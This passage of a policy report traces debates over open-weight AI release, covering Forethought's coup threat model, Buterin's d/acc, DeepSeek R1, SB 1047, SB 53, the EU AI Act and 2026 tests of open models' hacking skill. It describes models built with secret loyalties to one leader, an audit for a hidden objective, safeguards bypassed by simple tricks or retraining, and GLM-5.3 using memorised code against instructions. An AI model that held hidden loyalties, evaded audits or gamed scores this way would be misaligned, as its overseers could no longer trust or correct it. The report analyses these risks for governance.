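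| Governing AI | Very little | Legislation, independent boards, citizens' assemblies |

A system that finds new medicines, for example, might also find new poisons. Only a few researchers need to operate it for everyone to have the medicines. Seger and Ovadya's group give governance priority over the other goals, because people with a real say might decide to restrict a model, as they already restrict some drugs.

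They also saw a problem with Stability AI's defence of releasing Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it had decided on everyone's behalf that the model should be public. Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, was in the same position with Llama. Publishing a model spreads control over it, but the public has no say in whether to publish.

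Seger and Ovadya's group suggest giving the public a say through assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, who would hear from experts and then make recommendations. Meta had already used such assemblies for other difficult questions. Assemblies could be fairer than a vote among interested parties, since people who volunteer for a consultation are rarely typical of the public. But a company can ignore an assembly's advice unless the law makes it binding, and in 2023 no such assembly had authority over the release of a model.

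All of these alternatives depend on the continued consent of a company or a government. Either can cancel a research programme, and a new government can abolish an oversight board. A published model cannot be recalled, which alarms people worried about misuse but protects those who fear what a future government might do. Seger's proposals spread the benefits of AI reasonably well, but they offer little protection if the institutions that would run them collapse.

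### The fear of coups among effective altruists

Effective altruists have written some of the most detailed warnings about concentrated power. Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, did most of their research while working at Open Philanthropy. The report argues that a handful of people could seize control of a country, even an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

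Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them. If AI systems do these jobs, a leader may no longer need anyone's cooperation. AI could also be built to secretly serve one person, and a few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves. Forethought combines these dangers in a fictional story about the head of a government AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. The army then deploys robots that run on those models, and he orders the robots to surround the White House.

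This would remove the check that mattered at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman returned because hundreds of employees refused to work without him. A laboratory's staff could also block a chief executive who was trying to seize power, but only while the laboratory still needed them.

Forethought wants developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, let independent auditors search for secret loyalties, and protect their models even from their own executives. It also wants them to share their AI's abilities with more people, to an extent that depends on the ability:

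| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Design weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies watching |
| Find and exploit software flaws | First the people who defend critical systems, then a wider group |
| Carry out AI research | Employees and outside auditors |
| Plan strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups, including all major political parties |

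Forethought does not include open weights among its remedies. It acknowledges that making every ability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but it worries that terrorists and hostile states would benefit too. It prefers to give dangerous abilities to several trusted groups that would watch one another. It says most abilities could be made public with negligible risk. But a company can provide public access through a hosted service without publishing any weights.

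Publishing an older model might do little to prevent a coup. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully took over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three ordinary years, about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If that happened, people with a six-month-old open model could be hopelessly outmatched. To prevent this, developers would have to publish their best models immediately, and anyone could retrain those models to help with a coup or an attack.

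Openness would help more in searching for secret loyalties. Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Weights published without the data would be less useful, which supports the stricter definition of open source. Auditors could get the same access privately, but then everyone else would have to trust whoever chose them.

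Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove the safeguards it proposes. It answers that a government can't rewrite its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if it looked easy. Open-source advocates may find this too trusting, since the plan relies on institutions that a coup would attack. But Forethought agrees with them that governments shouldn't merge AI development into a single national project. It reasons that nobody outside could check such a project, and makes an exception only where governments need to merge development to reduce other risks.

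### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that AI might cause human extinction, but also that many plans to prevent this would give a small group dangerous power. In nine Twitter polls, each naming a different group, he had asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by that group. The majority chose delay every time. His followers are not a random sample, but the result shows that people can oppose a monopoly without wanting AI as soon as possible.

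Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His examples included cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, more secure software and better ways to check claims online. If buildings filtered out viruses, a published model that helped someone make a virus would do less damage, and nobody would have to monitor what people did with their computers. The idea resembles Kevin Esvelt's search for defences that work whether or not scientists publish dangerous findings.

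He doubted that a balance between many powerful AIs would be stable, because one might pull ahead. In January 2025 he described an emergency measure in case defences weren't ready in time. Large AI chips would need fresh electronic signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so the bodies could slow AI everywhere but couldn't single out a rival. Chips in ordinary people's computers would be exempt.

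This scheme would limit what its operators could do with their power, whereas most proposals for controlling AI rely on trusting the operators. But all the major countries would have to agree to it, and chipmakers would have to build it into their products years in advance. Defensive acceleration also doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model today. Publication becomes much safer if the defences come first, but new buildings and vaccines usually take longer than new models.

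### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of its R1 model. Anyone could use, change or sell it. R1 worked through problems in writing before it answered, and it did about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, which OpenAI had first shown the public four months earlier. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

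DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million. This left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so it understated what a newcomer would have to spend. Still, two trends that Forethought describes help explain how a smaller company could catch up. The cost of developing a leading model was growing about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed to match a given level of performance was falling by two-thirds each year. At those rates, if a leading model costs $100 million today, a new leading model in two years would cost about $625 million, but matching today's performance would cost only about $11 million.

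LeCun said that R1 showed open models overtaking closed ones, and that DeepSeek had built on published research and software, including Meta's. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had not stopped a rival from learning from its models by keeping their weights secret.

R1's open weights also let others change what the model would say. R1 either avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated official Chinese positions on them. Within a month Perplexity, an American search company, had retrained the weights to remove this censorship and published the result. People who rely on a closed model can't do that. But the same kind of retraining can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

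Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought R1 made American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China more important. He argued that without millions of chips China would fall behind, and the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. He trusted democracies with that lead, but it would still concentrate power, and people in other countries would have no vote. Brooks said on a Lawfare podcast that if the United States cut off its open technology, China and others would supply theirs instead. For people worried about misuse, R1 meant that American companies could no longer keep strong models from the public just by not releasing their own. A rule against publishing such models would have to cover Chinese developers too.

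## Licensing proposals, lobbying and EA money, 2023 to 2025

American lawmakers had been discussing rules for the most capable models for almost two years when DeepSeek published R1. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of anyone who broke its safety rules. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source projects. That summer Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his colleagues, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested licences as one way to enforce safety standards. In September two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, also proposed a licensing body. People who had argued in essays about whether developers should publish their models now had to consider that a law might forbid it.

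### Which rules would have stopped open release

None of these three plans banned open weights, so their effect depended on the conditions a regulator attached. A developer with a licence to train a large model could still publish it, unless the licence required the developer to monitor users or cut off criminals, which nobody can do with an open model. If possessing or running the model also required a licence, everyone who downloaded it would need one, which would effectively ban public release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes restricting open weights more directly. Regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers, and the public could not download the weights of any system in the top tier.

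Some safety advocates preferred to make developers liable for harm that others did with their models. Under an ordinary negligence rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, so it could publish a model after testing it thoroughly. Under strict liability, it would have to pay damages however careful it had been. A university or nonprofit could hardly risk publishing a capable model under strict liability, because it could neither see nor stop what strangers did with their copies.

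A third proposal would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. This would hardly burden open developers if it covered only the copies on their own machines, but it would make open release unlawful if it covered every copy, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Requiring safeguards that users can't remove would have the same effect, since researchers don't know how to make them.

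### Open Philanthropy in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, was paying for AI specialists across the federal government. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings and put the number of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks at more than a dozen. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had a fellow. Blumenthal had one too, who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government. Critics told Politico that it was a conflict of interest, and that it drew Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

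Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Horizon took no policy positions, let the fellows and their host offices choose their work, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Open Philanthropy had set up the programme and given it almost $3 million for its first class, but he said he had run it independently.

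Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, and some of the fellows had published essays against effective altruists' warnings of apocalypse. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. A donor can influence policy without giving orders by paying for staff who already share its concerns. But the policy work described in the article concerned chip exports to China, not open models.

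Open Philanthropy also gave $16 million to RAND, the research institute that later ran one of the bioweapons trials. Its president, Jason Matheny, has long-standing ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy said he had used the first $5.5 million to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. The other $10.5 million arrived in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and in December Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft it.

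In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation from Matheny. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress, and that it would protect "powerful and established AI companies". RAND's spokespeople said that its researchers had given technical advice when officials asked and that Matheny had played no part in writing the order.

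Cruz asked a reasonable question but got some facts wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, though most of its money came from Moskovitz. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but VentureBeat had reported in January that Matheny had left the trust at the end of 2023. The order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It did not require a licence or stop anyone from publishing weights.

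Effective altruists found an inexpensive way to influence AI policy by concentrating their money on it when few people in Congress understood AI. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, Lazzaro notes, but spread it over many issues. EA donors also helped to fund the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists at news organisations. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell fellows wrote often about AI safety and regulation. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that officials had been studying AI's risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that nobody had duped them.

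### SB 1047

The dispute moved to California in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill's early and final versions differed so much that people arguing about "SB 1047" were often describing different versions.

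The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the early version of the bill. Before training a large model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous abilities, including any that outside experts might add by retraining the model later. If it couldn't, it needed a kill switch and safeguards that users could not remove or bypass. This version would have effectively banned the open release of any model with a serious chance of being dangerous, because few developers could rule out everything a stranger might do and none could make safeguards permanent.

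| | April 2024 | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power |
| Developer's main duty | Rule out dangerous abilities, or add safeguards that users can't bypass | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| People who retrain the model | The original developer must set requirements for them | No duties if they spend less than $10 million |
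| Shutdown | A kill switch | Only for copies the developer controls |
| Paperwork | A certificate to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury | A signed statement to the attorney general |

The AI Alliance, a group led by IBM and Meta, objected to the shutdown rule because developers lose control of a model once someone else downloads it, according to a letter quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). This was a good objection to the early drafts, but Wiener had already answered that the rule would apply only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) told open-source users that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The draft before the committee was less clear, because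 it limited the rule to modified copies that the developer controlled but put no such limit on the original model. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied the limit to both.

Retraining was a harder problem. In the June draft, a person who retrained a model became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared this threshold with what was known about GPT-4. According to a leak, OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Customers could start to change the behaviour of OpenAI's models with about 200,000 tokens, a 65-millionth of that number. The original developer would therefore have had to guarantee the model's safety through nearly every change anyone was likely to make, and the committee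 doubted that this was possible.

In August Wiener added the $10 million threshold. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as further protection for "the open-source ecosystem". It did protect people who modify models, since hardly any of them spend that much. It gave much less protection to a company that published the weights, because the company still had to consider in its tests what would happen if others removed the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200, far below the threshold.

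Other changes helped publishers more. They had to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" of safety that earlier drafts had required. They were responsible only for very large harms that their model had caused or "materially enabled", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon. Harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so the bill contained a simple version of marginal risk. Calvin added that the bill would still cover a model that pieced together a weapon from obscure virology papers, because an ordinary person could not do that. The state could seek a penalty only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The limit for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or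 $10 million if that cost was $100 million, though a court could also award damages.

As passed, SB 1047 would have barred a developer from publishing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its copies would help cause such a disaster, but it did not ban open release in general. A company might still have been able to sell access to the same model lawfully, because its filters and monitoring would have lowered the risk. The bill would therefore have restricted open developers more than closed ones once models became dangerous enough. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought no existing model came close to the threshold, which was about ten times the computing power used to train the most advanced ones.

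Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expected the law to get stricter. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* he called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". He believed supporters who said the bill was the bare minimum, but wished they were more open about where it was leading, since many of them regarded open-source AI as close to an existential threat.

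### The charge of regulatory capture

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, compared the campaign for AI rules with Prohibition. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. He likened people who sincerely feared AI to the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from competition to the bootleggers. He expected the executives to win and form a cartel. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said large companies were encouraging fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

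They had some evidence. Altman had asked for licences, and so had Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Both companies could afford the lawyers and testing a licence would require. If closed models stayed legal and open ones did not, the companies' customers would lose a free alternative.

But when California proposed an actual law, SB 1047, most of the companies one would expect from Ng's explanation to support it opposed it.

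| | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules |
| Google, Meta | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Andrew Ng | Opposed |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face | Warned jointly of harm to open development |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (AI researchers) | Supported |

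The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations also opposed the bill. Incumbents spent the summer trying to defeat it, so they probably did not design it to protect themselves. Altman may have meant what he said in 2023 and disliked this bill, or he may have been more willing to support regulation when it was vague.

Anthropic best supports Andreessen and Ng's argument, because it sold closed models and ended up mildly in favour of the bill. It also asked for weaker enforcement and got it, as Wiener adopted many of its amendments. But its founders had worried about catastrophic risk before they had a product, so its position fitted both its beliefs and its interests. Ian Bremmer, head of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that people were wrong to assume the push to secure model weights came only from "cynical business calculations". A company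 can also keep its weights secret without fearing catastrophe. Nick Frosst of Cohere, an OpenAI competitor, said his company protected its weights because losing them would hurt its business, and that he did not think language models threatened humanity's existence.

Companies that published weights lobbied as well. In late 2023 the French company Mistral, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed, pressed for lighter European rules on general-purpose models, and the French government supported it. Three months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new model whose weights it did not publish. Marc Andreessen had earlier accused AI companies that called for regulation of acting out of self-interest, but in August 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws.

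Ng and Andreessen were therefore mostly wrong about which companies wanted strict laws, but they had a better argument about the laws' effects. A law can give closed companies an advantage even if those companies opposed it and its supporters had no commercial motive.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Open-source groups celebrated, but *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open models. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A law that met this objection would have covered more models, including many open ones. He also objected to the bill's strict rules for the most basic uses of large models. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before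 acting. Wiener's reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of "massive corporations".

DeepSeek soon gave Newsom a good example. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token of text. The model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

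6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a thirtieth of SB 1047's computing threshold, and the reported cost of $5.6 million was about an eighteenth of the bill's $100 million minimum, so the bill would not have applied to the open model that most alarmed American companies in 2025.

Wiener returned with Senate Bill 53, which followed the recommendations of experts Newsom had convened. Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill would require the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most critical incidents. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

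SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that had worried open developers most. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* explains that SB 53 did not make developers liable for harm done with their models, and that Wiener had designed it to avoid burdening people who used or fine-tuned open models. It had no shutdown rule and no ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company could describe how it tested for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and then release the weights. The law helps outsiders detect when a developer breaks its own safety promises, but it doesn't stop developers from promising very little.

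### Washington and Brussels

Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing weights. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024, two months before Newsom's veto. According to Toh and Jain's summary, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor open models and to act as they became more capable. The NTIA compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology, much as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended.

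The request for this study was in the part of the order that Cruz accused RAND of shaping. If EA donors paid to influence that part in order to suppress open models, they achieved very little.

The weakness of the NTIA's advice was that if monitoring revealed a dangerous open model, officials could restrict only the next one.

The European Union chose to regulate straight away and to exempt some open models. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to do this, though it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. These rules took effect in August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it sets conditions based on how many users a company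 has. Meta's Llama licence has such a condition, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are published. Meta said it had trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so all these duties would apply to the developer of a new model trained on that scale. The model underlying R1 was below the threshold, though the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk for other reasons.

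The Act allows open release above the threshold, but an open developer would have to do nearly all of its work on reducing risks before publishing the weights. This makes the European rule stricter for open models than any rule in force in the United States, and more predictable than SB 1047's test of unreasonable risk.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, went further than the NTIA and encouraged open models. It argued that start-ups, universities and businesses with confidential data needed them, and that they might become the standard for companies and researchers around the world. The administration wanted that standard to be American. It promised to help researchers and start-ups get computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models, but left developers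 to decide whether to publish their models. The plan also called for government testing of the most capable models for national security risks, and proposed that federally funded laboratories should buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers.

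## Open models that find software flaws, 2026

On 7 April 2026, nine months after the AI Action Plan encouraged open models, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public even as a closed service. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by five Anthropic staff, calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to attack a computer) from start to finish by itself. It explains that Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability and wanted defenders to have a head start. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical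 software.

Glasswing applied the idea of coordinated disclosure to a tool that finds thousands of flaws. Anthropic chose the partners, and everyone else had to rely on them to find and report the important flaws.

By mid-June, the US government had also restricted access to Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main difference between them is that Mythos lacks Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the Trump administration was still debating how to release them, over concerns about safety and national security. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reported that officials then allowed a limited return of the Mythos models.

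The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used the episode to promote its open-weight model GLM-5.2. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) argued that the main attraction of open weights was now "supply certainty" rather than price, because no company or government can switch off a copy on a customer's own machines. The customer has to pay for the hardware and take over the safety work in return.

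### How far behind the open models were

Glasswing's head start could last only until somebody published a comparable model. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. UK AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

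The institute matched each open model with older closed models that had done about as well, and counted the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that usually require ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a group of simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, required a 32-step attack that the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

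| Open model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

UK AISI had less confidence in the network results because it had only a few networks. A model can also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, even if it knows how to do the next step. None of the networks had staff trying to stop the attack, but the institute had not tried to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

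The estimate covered only models up to the level of Opus 4.6. UK AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and it said it could not predict from its figures whether open models would make similar jumps.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker can make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which may partly make up for the DeepSeek model's lower ability.

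The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how powerful an exploit it can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI turned off the companies' filters on the closed models, so the scores reflect what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

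These scores were less alarming than the first reports. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had said that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, and that two security companies had found it on par with leading American models. One of them, Graphistry, suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the output of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without permission. Z.ai did not respond. If Graphistry was right, the closed companies' own models were helping to shorten the lag. A developer that trained its models this way could follow the leaders closely but would find it hard to overtake them.

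The lag also depends on the test. In April, dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reported results on ten private scenarios built from flaws that dualuse researchers had found, including one at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, the version before GLM-5.2, did better than Opus 4.6, which was then only about two months old.

Moonshot AI opened another open model, Kimi K3, to users on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. In between, the two government institutes published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier. In ten attempts K3 finished The Last Ones once, while the best closed models had finished it six or seven times. It never gained full control of a target in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.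 The institutes could warn people a few days before the weights came out, but they couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing them.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had the same base model as GLM-5.2 but much more training on long practical tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, though Z.ai wrote on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that its hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The table shows Z.ai's own results.

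| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find known flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: build exploits for Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploits built in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai's page labels Anthropic's model Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen of Reuters call it Mythos 5. Whichever it was, GLM-5.3 had caught up with it at finding flaws but was still far behind at exploiting them. This mix of abilities favoured defence a little, because a maintainer can often fix a flaw as soon as somebody points it out, while an attacker also needs a working exploit. That advantage was shrinking quickly, though, since GLM-5.3 had more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores in two months.

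According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai also reported that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, while Axios describes over 1,000 as high or critical.

The company held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security tests, strengthen the model's safeguards and let selected partners use it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which had worked with Z.ai on the risk framework for open models, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. Z.ai admitted that once the weights were public it could not control how people changed or used the model. It still thought publication would help defenders, especially volunteers and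 small security teams that Anthropic had not invited into Glasswing, and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less optimistic. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August he linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sold a competing model, so Brockman had a commercial reason to criticise Z.ai. But he did not generally favour regulation, since he had personally helped to start a political fund against strict AI laws.

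Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user can account for many downloads. The model has 753 billion parameters, which fill about 753 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each. That is many times what a home computer has, so a teenager is unlikely to run the model at home, but a criminal gang could rent the machines to run it.

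### What other people found in GLM-5.3

CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues report. Anthropic followed on 29 September with a test that gave GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview 410 attempts each at building exploits, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could be due to chance. In July, UK AISI had not known whether an open model would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. On this test, GLM-5.3 had repeated it less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

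Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple tricks bypassed them in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the trick, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but that defenders could also benefit.

The finding about safeguards matters less than it may seem, because even if GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request, somebody with the weights could have retrained it to comply, as people did with Llama 2 in two days. CAISI had made the same point about GLM-5.2. Anthropic's result still shows that Z.ai's two weeks of extra work had not produced strong safeguards, even against people who did not modify the weights.

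Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 costs much less. Newsroom America (2026) contrasts the caution of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the views of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Nvidia has an interest too, as Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, because it gains financially when many organisations, none strong enough to do without its chips, train and run models. Artzi's own research depends on open models.

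Testers that don't sell models broadly agreed about GLM-5.3's abilities. Irregular, a security company, tested it on 13 simulated multi-step attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Japan's AI safety institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

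Irregular also found that some of the scores may partly reflect memory of public code. In a separate test, its staff planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 search for them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which made the altered part easier to spot. It did so even when instructed not to reproduce code from memory. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so it may not change how the models rank. But a high score on public code may overstate how well any of them would do on a private program absent from their training data.

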